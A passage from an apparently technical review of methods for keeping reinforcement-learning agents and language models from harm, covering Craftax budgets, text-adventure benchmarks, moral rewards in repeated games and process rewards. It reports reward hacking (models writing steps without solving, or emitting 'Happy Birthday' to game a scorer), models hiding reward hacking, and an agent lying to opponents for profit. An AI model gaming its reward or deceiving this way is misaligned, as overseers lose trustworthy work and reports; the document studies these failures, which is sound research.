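The per-episode agent kills at least as often as the Lagrangian one. It kills in about half of its episodes (Singh and colleagues give both 48 and 56 percent) but almost always stops at one kill. The Lagrangian agent nearly matches this pattern without any rule about single episodes. Singh and colleagues describe the difference in the worst tenth as statistically significant, although the ranges they report, 1.04 ± 0.07 and 1.14 ± 0.03, just touch.

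The gap to the linear agent is much larger but harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues think the comparison favours that agent because its return is higher. But it also kills almost twice as often, and if an agent kills more, its bad episodes will tend to be worse under any method.

To check whether the extra observation, rather than the rule, explained the result, a control experiment gave agents the running totals but trained them with a linear penalty. At a return of 32.5, the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 1.12 kills, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary linear agent at 32.9. The running totals alone therefore made little difference. However, the control never reached a return of 34, where the main comparison takes place, so it does not show what a linear agent with this information would do at that level.

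Raising the budget k from 1 to 2 to 4 increased the worst-tenth average from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10, but surprisingly, the average return slipped from 34.2 to 34.0 to 33.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation lies in the first kill. A likely reason is that Craftax rewards each achievement only once per episode, so a second cow provides food but no new achievement. That makes No Killing a fairly easy test of restraint, because an agent that has used its budget gains little by killing again.

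Sustainability would be a better test of accumulation, and the gap between the methods was wider on it. At a return of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations under the per-episode rule and 3.73 under the Lagrangian. Ten percent of episodes had more than one violation under the per-episode rule, compared with 55 percent under the Lagrangian. But if a tenth of a run's episodes have at least two violations, its worst tenth must average at least two. The figures of 1.14 and 10 percent can therefore both be right only if the three runs differed greatly, and Singh and colleagues do report that one run collapsed. The agents also had little reason to use their budget, because an extra unit of wood was worth 1.1 points and the penalty for each violation was 1.

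The Proportional Force dilemma showed almost nothing about restraint, because even unpenalized agents rarely attacked from a distance. It did expose a weakness in learned scoring rules. Singh and colleagues had also trained a small network to imitate their scoring rule, using pairs of episodes that the rule had ranked. The training data for this dilemma included no episode with more than one violation, and at high game rewards the network scored episodes with three violations higher than episodes with one. Agents trained on the network's scores lost about 1.5 points of return and were no safer.

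The compliance results for No Killing held in runs with γ = 1, where the telescoping is exact. Singh and colleagues estimate that using γ = 0.99 lowered return by about 3 points for No Killing and had the opposite effect for Sustainability. The agent gives up about the same amount of return to stay within a budget of one kill, so the discount can affect return as much as the budget does.

### When an episode limit is hard to keep

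*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier, stricter version of the per-episode approach. It adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state and replaces the normal reward with a large penalty once the budget runs out. In theory, an infinite penalty forces every episode to stay within the limit, if any policy can. Singh and colleagues leave a comparison with this method to future work.

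Tetteh and Fleming tested it in four single-run settings on a navigation task, and none kept the worst tenth of episodes within the budget. Three other families of stronger constraints also failed. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped earning reward, but their worst episodes stayed far over the budget. On tasks where a simulated body had to move without exceeding a speed limit, several methods succeeded, including ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower target, though that was tested only in single runs.

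Tetteh and Fleming suggest that worst cases can be controlled when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On one navigation task, only 7 percent of their method's episodes were safe. At least one method succeeded on each movement task, but none succeeded on any navigation task, so they cannot rule out that another difference between the two kinds of task explains the results. Still, their explanation fits Craftax, where growing plants gives the agent a good alternative to killing.

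Averages cause a similar problem when language models are trained to be safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes models whose average harm score was acceptable although nearly half of their responses were unsafe. Very cautious responses received negative harm scores, which cancelled the positive scores of harmful ones. In Craftax, an episode without violations counts as zero, so it can lower the average but can't cancel violations in other episodes.

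Peng and colleagues stopped giving credit for extra caution and penalized only unsafe responses. With the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, 96 percent of responses were safe by their automatic measure, compared with 91 percent for a method that constrained average safety. When GPT-4 judged safety, the shares were 72 and 51 percent. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) still constrains the average, arguing that enforcing safety on every response makes training brittle. Both papers study individual responses, so neither tests whether harm builds up over a series of actions.

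The Craftax detector is nearly perfect because it reads the game's internal state. Its known errors are small, such as missing a kill when a new creature replaces the dead one in the same step. Detectors outside simulation miss far more violations. Under a budget of one kill, an agent that kills twice would keep its full game reward if the detector missed one of the kills.

Singh and colleagues also chose every limit by hand, including the wood budget and the five-tile distance. Under the distance rule, shooting a far-off archer counts as an unprovoked attack, even if the archer is already firing. A program can recognise and count every violation in the study as soon as it happens. None of the dilemmas includes a harmless-looking step that becomes harmful only because of what the agent does later.

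## Text-adventure experiments with actions labelled for harm

A program can count kills and units of wood by reading a game's memory, but it can't count lies, bribes or betrayals that way, because whether a remark is a lie depends on the story. To study these harms, researchers turned to text adventures, in which the player reads a description of a scene and then types or picks an action. The stories are long, most scenes offer several ways forward, and people can read the text in advance and label the harmful actions. The agent then plays freely while software adds up the labels on the actions it takes.

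### Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the lines that run when something morally significant happens. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2 and lying 1. A label of bad means only that the act has something bad about it, which other considerations could outweigh.

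The games' own scoring often favours harm. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained agents in which the language model GPT-2 suggests possible actions and a second network estimates the value of each. A classifier trained on everyday moral judgements then scored the actions. In one version, a flagged action reduced the agent's reward by 0.5. In the other, called policy shaping, the system subtracted 10 from a flagged action's estimated value before the agent chose, which effectively banned it. The researchers also ran both versions with the true labels in place of the classifier. The table gives the total seriousness of harmful acts towards others in an average episode.

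| Use of the moral score | With the classifier | With the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| 10 subtracted from the value at the moment of choice | 1.90 | 0.13 |

Policy shaping did better in both columns, with almost no loss of progress through the games. With the classifier, it reduced harm by 39 percent on these figures, although the text of the paper also gives 64 percent. But the experiment compares a mild penalty with a near-total ban. An immoral act that earns a full point still brings a net gain when the penalty is 0.5, and the penalty of 10 in Craftax almost eliminated violations. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what a larger penalty in the reward would have achieved.

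The results also provide little evidence about long plots. Every version of the agent averaged less than 4 percent completion across the games, in episodes of at most 100 actions. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games and include few unnecessary immoral acts, have an average harm score of 14.12. The agents seldom got far enough to face the harmful acts that later puzzles require, or to see an early action rewarded much later.

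The classifier was also limited by its input, which was only the word "I" followed by the action. It would score "I pour the wine" without any information about what was in the bottle. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty in the reward has a basic advantage here, because the action can be scored after its consequences are known.

Newer language models get much further. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave them up to 500 steps in each of the same 25 games. OpenAI's GPT-5 made 37.8 percent progress with an average harm score of 17.2, which rose to 70.0 percent progress and a harm score of 21.8 when it had the official hint booklets. More progress did not always bring more harm, since the hints raised the progress of OpenAI's o3 from 30.9 to 60.4 percent while its harm score fell slightly, from 18.7 to 17.2. Phan and colleagues tested finished models without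 training them, unlike the repeated-game experiments that train language models with a moral reward. They also warn that a harm total grows with the number of steps, and recommend dividing by that number when episodes differ in length.

### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In 2023 Pan and colleagues introduced a larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, in which the player picks from a list of actions instead of typing them. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe it as 134 games with more than 572,000 scenarios, and use it to compare ways of making an agent behave better. It has three kinds of label:

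- *Ethical violations* are acts such as deception, killing, stealing, spying and manipulation. The benchmark defines thirteen types, and Mujtaba and colleagues use the ten most frequent. The score is the number of scenes with a violation.
- *Power* measures the player's physical, economic and social influence and effect on others' well-being. The score adds up the amounts over all scenes.
- *Disutility* is harm to other characters' well-being. The score is the number of scenes in which their well-being falls.

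All three scores are scaled so that a player who picks actions at random averages 100. A violation score of 150 means 50% more violations than random play. Points are instead a percentage of the points available in the game, and the random player gets 11.98%.

These games were still part of safety testing for leading models in December 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests are two of the six tests in its risk index.

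### Two ways to steer the agent

The first method is the *artificial conscience*, which Pan and colleagues applied during training. The agent learns an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action a in scene s. Classifiers score the action for immorality, power and disutility, and the system replaces its value with

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if the harm score is above a threshold, and Q(s, a) otherwise

The penalty λ is set separately for each of the three kinds of harm. Suppose bribing a guard has a value of 8 and waiting for the guard to leave has a value of 5. If λ is 2, the bribe's value falls to 6 and the agent still chooses it. If λ is 4, the bribe's value falls to 4 and the agent waits. Like the stronger method in Jiminy Cricket, the penalty changes which action the agent chooses without changing the game's reward.

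The second method, *test-time policy shaping*, needs no further training of the agent. Mujtaba and colleagues take an agent trained only on game points and turn its values into probabilities, P_RL, which favour high-value actions. A classifier for one type of harm, such as deception, produces a second set of probabilities, P_attribute, which favour the actions least likely to involve it. The agent then chooses according to a mixture:

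π(a) = (1 − α) × P_RL(a) + α × P_attribute(a)

The weight α ranges from 0, where only the trained agent determines the action, to 1, where only the classifier does. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to bribing the guard and the classifier assigns 0.05, the mixture at α = 0.5 still selects the bribe 47.5 percent of the time.

### Results on ten games

Mujtaba and colleagues chose the ten test games with the best coverage of the labels and trained a separate agent on each. Their classifiers were trained on other games. The last row of the table shows an agent that uses the true labels to avoid harm.

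| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.67 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.65 | 105.7 | 106.3 | 106.3 |
| Mixed at half weight | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 102.5 |
| Mixed at full weight | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
| True labels | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 | 66.4 |

The agent with the conscience kept 93 percent of the points and avoided most of the excess violations. The mixed agents committed slightly fewer violations but lost far more points, about 47 percent at half weight and 60 percent at full weight.

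No single agent achieved the figures for mixing. Mujtaba and colleagues steered a separate agent away from each type of violation, and 94.7 is the average of these agents' total violations. At full weight, the agent steered away from killing scored 50.4 for killing, and the agent steered away from deception scored 64.6 for deception. The table doesn't show any one agent making both of these large reductions. Steering away from one type of violation can encourage another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because in many scenes the alternative to violence is a lie. Even the agents with the true labels averaged 82.3, since each avoided only one type of violation, and in some scenes every available action is a violation.

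The full-weight agent scores low because the classifier rates all the choices about equally when none involves the targeted harm, so the agent plays almost at random. Its 11.9 points are practically the random player's score. At half weight, the same effect makes long plans more likely to fail, including harmless ones. Suppose a goal requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two innocent options, and the trained agent gets each one right with probability 0.9. It reaches the goal 35 percent of the time. Mixing in a coin toss at half weight lowers the probability for each choice to 0.7, and the agent then reaches the goal only 3 percent of the time.

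A further experiment by Mujtaba and colleagues suggests that this disruption accounts for the drop in total violations more than any moral guidance does. They reversed the classifiers to steer the agent *towards* harm. At a weight of 0.2, agents averaged 19.2 points and 106.0 violations when steered away from violations, and 19.3 points and 107.8 violations when steered towards them. Both totals are far below the original agent's 162. It seems that any interference takes the agent off its high-scoring route, so it no longer commits the violations along that route.

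The classifiers' own influence is much clearer on the harm that each one targets. At a weight of 0.8, the deception score was 70.6 when the classifier steered away from deception and 158.8 when it steered towards it. The method therefore works for someone who wants less of one specific harm and can't retrain the agent. The conscience looks better for reducing violations in general, because its total was about the same as that of mixing at a weight of 0.2 and it earned 8 more points. This is likely because an agent trained with the conscience can learn other routes to points, whereas mixing only interrupts the route the agent already knows.

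Training an agent with the conscience does not protect it from someone who later controls its choices. When Mujtaba and colleagues applied the reversed classifiers at a weight of 0.8 to agents trained with the conscience, the killing score rose from 102 to 163 and the deception score from 98 to 162.

The totals may also partly reflect how long each agent played, because they are summed over scenes. Mujtaba and colleagues note that agents can get into loops that lengthen a playthrough. The agent trained on points scores higher than the random player on every type of harm, from 130 for spying to 197 for trespassing, which is roughly what longer play would produce. Results also varied widely between the ten games. That agent's killing score averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190. The reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and economic power were not statistically significant.

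### How good the classifiers were

The classifiers for mixing had an average accuracy of 88.8 percent and an average recall of 89.6 percent, so they found about nine in ten of the choices that carried a given label. Both figures make the classifiers look better than they are, because harmful choices are rare. Only about 100 of the nearly 20,000 choices are labelled as killing, so a classifier that never flagged killing would be more than 99 percent accurate.

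The F1 score, a stricter measure that combines recall with the share of flagged choices that are harmful, averaged only 24.4 percent. Based on the published figures, about one flag in nine was correct for killing and about one in 75 for unfairness. Mujtaba and colleagues accept these false alarms because they think a missed violation is worse than an unnecessary warning.

False alarms affect mixing less than they would a fixed penalty. The mixture depends on how the choices in a scene compare, so if the classifier wrongly flags all of them equally, little changes except that the agent acts more randomly. In a moral reward, the same false alarms could make the agent stop acting, as in the water-tank example.

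### What a label on each choice leaves out

Each choice in MACHIAVELLI gets its labels from the scene it leads to, according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025). A choice is therefore judged by what happens one step ahead, and an episode's score is the sum of these judgements.

In a hypothetical game set at a royal court, the player befriends the king's doctor, learns which medicine the king takes, and recommends a wine that reacts badly with it. The king dies four scenes later. None of the player's choices leads directly to a scene of violence, so the plot may add nothing to the count of violations. If the annotators do label the death as a killing, it counts as one violation, the same as an impulsive stabbing. The conscience could at most penalize the choice just before the death, which may be unrelated to the plot.

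The violation labels cover some plots of this kind. The *intending harm* label applies when the player's character plans to hurt someone or expresses a wish to, and the harm has not yet happened. Jiminy Cricket also has labels for creating a risk and for releasing evil forces with no immediate effect. But these labels depend on what the game's author wrote. Annotators can label a character's murderous thoughts if the text mentions them, but they can't label an agent's learned knowledge that the wine leads to a profitable succession, because that knowledge comes from repeated play and doesn't appear in the story.

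The power labels are better at measuring accumulation. If a player buys up a valley's grain through a hundred fair purchases, none is a violation, but each adds to the economic total, so an observer can see the monopoly growing. The total does not show what the power is for, and a player who raises money for a hospital may score just as high. It also leaves out set-up steps that bring no influence, such as finding out which medicine the king takes.

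Disutility covers delayed harm better than the violation labels because it depends on how other characters fare rather than on whether the player broke a rule. If the valley starves in winter, the famine counts even though every purchase was fair. But the score only counts scenes, so it misses any harm the story never shows, and a scene of famine adds as much as a scene in which someone takes offence.

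These labels are more useful for evaluating a finished episode than for steering the agent during it. A famine is labelled when it happens, many choices after the purchases that caused it. If the reward included a penalty for the famine, credit assignment could in principle trace it back to those purchases. But the conscience and the mixing method act on the current choice, so they would need a classifier to predict the famine from a description of a market.

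In principle, the power and disutility measures could show whether steered agents replace obvious violations with harmful plots made of acceptable steps. If they did, violations would fall while disutility stayed high. In the ten games, violations and disutility fell together, which is mildly reassuring. But neither measure is an independent check, because the conscience penalized power and disutility directly, and the disutility figures for mixing come from agents that were steering away from disutility.

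An alternative is to judge the whole episode. *ATBench* (2026), a test for systems that monitor AI agents, gives each recorded task a single verdict of safe or unsafe. *RePolicy* (2026) describes its recordings, which average about nine turns, as cases where a failure may emerge only after several plausible actions. A single verdict can cover the plot against the king, but it doesn't identify the steps that made the plot work. *HINTBench* (2026) requires both a verdict on the episode and a list of its risky steps, in tasks where the user's instructions are harmless.

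Deciding which steps belong on such a list is difficult. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which trains a detector for harmful command sequences, explains that labelling every step of an attack as harmful would make the detector less useful for deciding when to intervene, while labelling the preparation as harmless may understate the danger. Its main labels mark only the steps that carry out the attack or are harmful in themselves. It also tests labels that mark a step according to the harmful steps that follow it. Under those labels, befriending the doctor could count as part of the murder, but only in a recording where the murder takes place.

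## Repeated-game experiments with moral rewards for language models

A repeated game is described by a few numbers, without the story of a text adventure, so researchers can calculate how much each choice will reduce later rewards. It also takes little enough compute that they can train a language model directly on a moral reward.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used these payoffs, with the first player's points given first:

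| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In a single round, a player who wants only points therefore defects. If both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

In the *iterated* version, the same two players meet round after round and can respond to earlier moves. Suppose one plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. If the other player defects once and then returns to cooperating, they get 4 and then 0, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 3 and 3. Defecting gains 1 point now but loses 3 in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if 1 > 3γ, or γ is below a third. The same threshold applies to permanent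 defection.

This makes the game a small test of long-run behaviour. An agent trained to maximise its own points should learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent if training credits each move with its later effects, and to defect if training counts only the current round.

### Training a small model

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the payoff table, both players' previous moves, and a question about which action would earn the most points. The prompt did not name the game and called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not repeat a textbook answer. The opponent played tit-for-tat in some runs and was a second model in training in others. The researchers updated the model after every five rounds against tit-for-tat, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that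 changes a policy in small steps. They averaged the results of five runs of 1,000 updates each.

They compared four rewards. The last column shows which move each one favours if only the current round counts.

| Reward | How it works | Best move in the current round |
|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | The model's own points | Defect |
| Betrayal penalty | −3 for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperate after cooperation; no preference after defection |
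| Joint welfare | Both players' points added together | Cooperate |
| Payoff plus penalty | The model's own points, with the same −3 for betrayal | Copy the partner's last move |

Against tit-for-tat, training largely produced the behaviour in the last column. With the game payoff, the model learned to defect almost every time. With the betrayal penalty, it almost never betrayed a cooperator and generally cooperated too, which the penalty did not require. With joint welfare, it settled into mutual cooperation. With the mixture, it cooperated about half the time but avoided betrayal. Two tit-for-tat players starting from random previous moves would behave the same way, with some pairs cooperating throughout, some defecting throughout and some alternating.

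The first result is surprising because, against tit-for-tat, steady defection earns 1 point a round and steady cooperation earns 3. The likely explanation is that training credited each answer with only that round's points. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own discounted points over the whole game. In a coin-dividing game, a model trained this way learned to cooperate without any moral reward when its partner followed a fixed strategy of answering cooperation with cooperation and greed with greed. The moral rewards in the earlier experiment may therefore have compensated for training that ignored later rounds as much as for selfishness.

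However, a long horizon isn't enough to sustain cooperation when both players are learning. Piche and colleagues found that models from several families drifted towards defection when they trained against themselves, because neither side reliably punished greed.

Tennant and colleagues also tried to train a model out of selfish play. They trained it on the game payoff for 500 updates, then on one of the two purely moral rewards for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not to the level of models trained on the moral reward from the start. They describe the retrained models' play in later tests as similar to that of the purely moral models, but also report that the retrained models fell further short of the moral standards than those models did.

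### What carried over to other situations

The researchers then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that played at random. The models trained with the betrayal penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator. The models trained on joint welfare cooperated in every game, including one where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1. They had apparently learned to cooperate, which maximized joint welfare in the training game, rather than to work out what would help both players.

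Even the models' tendency to cooperate depended partly on the format. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared moral and vice versa. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In a version without payoffs, the models chose whether to clean the house with a flatmate or leave the flatmate to clean alone. Their answers were closer to random but still leaned in the direction they had been trained.

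*Pedagogical Games* reports that training a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games transferred more widely, reducing harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated interactive environments. This worked with repeated *public goods games*, in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot, but not with two-player reciprocity games, the category that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The games also had to suit the model's ability.

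### Larger models

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) extended the method to models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, again training them against tit-for-tat. One version added to the game payoff a moral reward for the model's action. Another added a reward for the model's stated moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 0 to 4.

Singh then gave the models 30 short stories about topics such as corruption and whistleblowing, each with four possible choices. The unethical-choice score runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. Separately, Singh asked the models 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement.

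| Training | Unethical-choice score, Gemma-2-27B | ETHICS accuracy, 27B | Unethical-choice score, Gemma-2-9B | ETHICS accuracy, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 78.0% | 0.050 | 81.0% |
| Game payoff only | 0.046 | 77.5% | 0.083 | 81.0% |
| Payoff plus action reward | 0.035 | 66.5% | 0.072 | 83.0% |
| Payoff plus reasoning reward | 0.032 | 66.5% | 0.067 | 83.5% |

At 27 billion parameters, both moral rewards lowered the unethical-choice score, but the models got 23 more of the 200 questions wrong. Singh checked that the lost accuracy came from changed judgements, not garbled answers. This pattern could mean that the models had become too ready to condemn or that their moral judgement had worsened in general.

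The improvement in conduct is small, since the untrained model already scored close to 0, and it is limited to the largest model. At 9 billion parameters, the morally trained models made worse choices than the untrained one, though better than the model trained only on payoffs. With Llama-3.1-8B, training on payoffs alone lowered the score about as much as the moral rewards did.

Singh used 205 stories to test a variant of the training, with five runs, and the results are better evidence that the moral content of the rewards mattered at 27 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 0.060, models trained on random rewards scored about the same, and models trained on the action and reasoning rewards scored 0.041 and 0.045 respectively. Both moral rewards also made the 27-billion-parameter model much more, but not fully, resistant to hostile prompts.

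### Rewarding the action or the reasoning

A model can't easily earn a reward for its actions with words alone, but it learns little from that reward if it rarely misbehaves in training. The 27-billion-parameter model already cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds, and the action reward applied in only 10 of 3,040 attempts in the variant training. Singh suggests that even these rare cases influenced the model, but concedes that another rare reward with no moral content might have had the same effect.

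A reward for reasoning applies to every answer, so it provides much more feedback. But the model may just learn to write what the judge scores highly. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the judge gave nearly the same score every time, so the reward barely distinguished one action from another. Singh concludes that a model of this size may learn to talk morally without acting morally. The problem seemed to shrink in larger models, but nobody had checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements. Singh also cites evidence that training pressure on written reasoning can teach a model to hide its reward hacking rather than stop.

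An and Du (2026) combined the two kinds of reward in *MoralReason*. They used dilemmas on which people disagree, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which option each of three ethical theories favoured. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 119 dilemmas, with a separate run for each theory. Choosing the favoured option earned 3 points, choosing the other lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

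Because of that maximum, a wrong choice full of moral keywords earns 1 point, while a right choice without them earns 3. An and Du conclude that the model cannot gain by adding moral keywords to a wrong choice. This is true of the best policy, but they trained with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. If all four attempts at a dilemma make the wrong choice, training still reinforces the one with the most keywords.

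On 50 new dilemmas, the alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for duty-based ethics. It did not improve for virtue ethics, which the model already favoured. The score measures how strongly the model favours one theory over the other two, so 0.964 does not mean that 96 percent of its choices were right. An and Du picked the best score reached on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the result look better. They did not train a model on either reward alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the keywords contributed.

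*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a reward based only on the quality of its arguments. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and judged them against one another. After training, it used "must" and "should" more often, and reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3 percent. However, its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, and it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before. The model became more decisive but not a better judge, which a test of consistency alone would have missed.

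### What a one-move rule can miss

The betrayal penalty depends on one earlier move, so it can miss damage that builds up over many rounds. Suppose two agents never betray a cooperator but otherwise take whatever earns more points in the current round. They cooperate until one defects by mistake. The other retaliates, which the rule allows, and then the first does the same. From then on they take turns defecting, and together they earn 4 points a round instead of 6. Over the next 50 rounds they lose 100 points between them, and neither is penalised again.

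A reward for joint welfare counts that loss, but only for the two players. If the players were shops, cooperation could mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense, which is the worry about pricing algorithms. A model trained on joint welfare is also easy to exploit. In the coin game of Piche and colleagues, such models earned 49.9 points a round with each other but only 17.5 against a selfishly trained opponent, which earned 50.6.

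Piche and colleagues did better with *Advantage Alignment*, which trains a model to help its partner when its own recent results have been good and to withhold help when they have been bad. These models averaged 41.6 points with each other and lost narrowly to the selfish opponent, 26.2 to 30.0. Two of the eight training runs still ended with both models playing greedily.

The same game produced a clearer example of one action setting up a later one. Before claiming coins, each player sends a message about a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. A model trained to maximise its own points against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B sometimes lied about which hand wins so that its opponent would claim less. The message itself earns nothing, and the profit comes from the claim that follows, so a moral reward applied only to the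 claims would not penalise the lie.

The experiments with moral rewards did not test chains like this one. Tennant and colleagues showed the model only one previous round, and their test games lasted five rounds. As with the −10 penalty in the survival game, violations were easy to detect and the penalty exceeded the gain. The results show that a small model can learn a simple rule under these conditions, but they provide little evidence about harm that takes many steps to develop.

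### When ethics and payoff conflict

Other studies test models without training them. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated games with a moral setting. In one, a company can train its product on data that violates users' privacy to win customers from a rival. The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen3-235B to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Every model behaved less morally when a low payoff could end the game early. In the main experiments the opponents always cooperated or always defected, so a model that betrayed them never faced retaliation. The figures therefore measure willingness to give up points for ethical reasons, not foresight.

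In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents under pressure to survive chose which memes to post. They accepted harmful content from the first round, before they could have learned whether it increased their returns. The harmful option had the lower expected return in every event.

Instructions also affect the result. *HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether nine models would accept a loss to avoid running over animals on a simulated farm. Their choices varied widely, but the models almost always ran the animals over when the researchers removed references to moral behaviour from the initial prompt.

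## Experiments that score each step of a language model's work

The repeated games had so few possible moves that a fixed rule could score each one. No such rule exists for the steps of a proof or a long research task, so developers often train a second language model to score them. These scores, called process rewards, can be added to the reward for the final outcome or used in its place. Developers hope that if every step is sound, the whole sequence will be too.

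Credit assignment methods divide up a known outcome, whereas process rewards add a new judgement, which a model can learn to game. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that process rewards often work well for choosing among finished answers, but that their advantage is less clear in training, where they can lead to severe reward hacking.

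Most of the experiments use mathematics, and none scores harm. They are still informative about penalties, because researchers can compare the step scores with whether the final answer is right, which the scorer does not control.

### Adding up the scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a scorer on a dataset in which people had judged the correctness of individual reasoning steps. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of the scores from that step onward. With no discounting, and with r for a step's score and n for the number of steps, this is

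credit for step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

The table shows the scores from one training attempt, in which the model had to rotate a complex number and got it wrong. The last column applies the alternative that Cheng and colleagues propose.

| Step | Content | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
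| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the thinking steps positive credit and the solution steps negative credit, so training encourages thinking about the problem and discourages solving it. Stopping after the third step would have raised the total from 2.54 to 2.71.

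The models learned to do this. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven neatly titled steps about which identities to apply but never put in the numbers. Training that used the sum collapsed at training step 25, whether or not the researchers also rewarded correct answers. By training step 80, the average benchmark score had dropped to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training.

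### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the lowest score still to come:

credit for step t = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it

The reasoning is that the earlier steps led to the worst one, while the later steps cannot change the minimum. In the example, every step up to the seventh gets −0.70, so good thinking no longer makes up for a bad solution.

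In practice they use a softened version that needs little new code. It multiplies each score by a weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. Low scores get most of the weight, and a smaller T brings the total closer to the true minimum. At T = 0.1, the setting used in training, the example's total is −0.66.

The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

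| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Process rewards only, with the minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Both | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training with process rewards reached the same accuracy as training on answers in about 30 percent as many training steps. The version that combined the two needed correct answers for only a tenth of the problems. Its best average across the five benchmarks, 53.3 percent, depends heavily on AMC23, where it scored 82.5 percent and the other two trained versions of the same model each scored 60 percent. On the other four benchmarks, all three averaged between 45 and 46 percent.

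The scores also come from the best version of each model saved during training. This makes the runs with process rewards alone look better than they were, since all of them eventually failed, one at step 270. The models began to answer with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score that doesn't take into account that nothing follows.

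Taking the minimum step score does not prevent this, because a model judged by its worst step can most reliably avoid a low score by attempting very little. If the model in the first table had stopped after its thinking steps, its lowest score would have been 0.75, higher than that of any honest attempt with one doubtful step.

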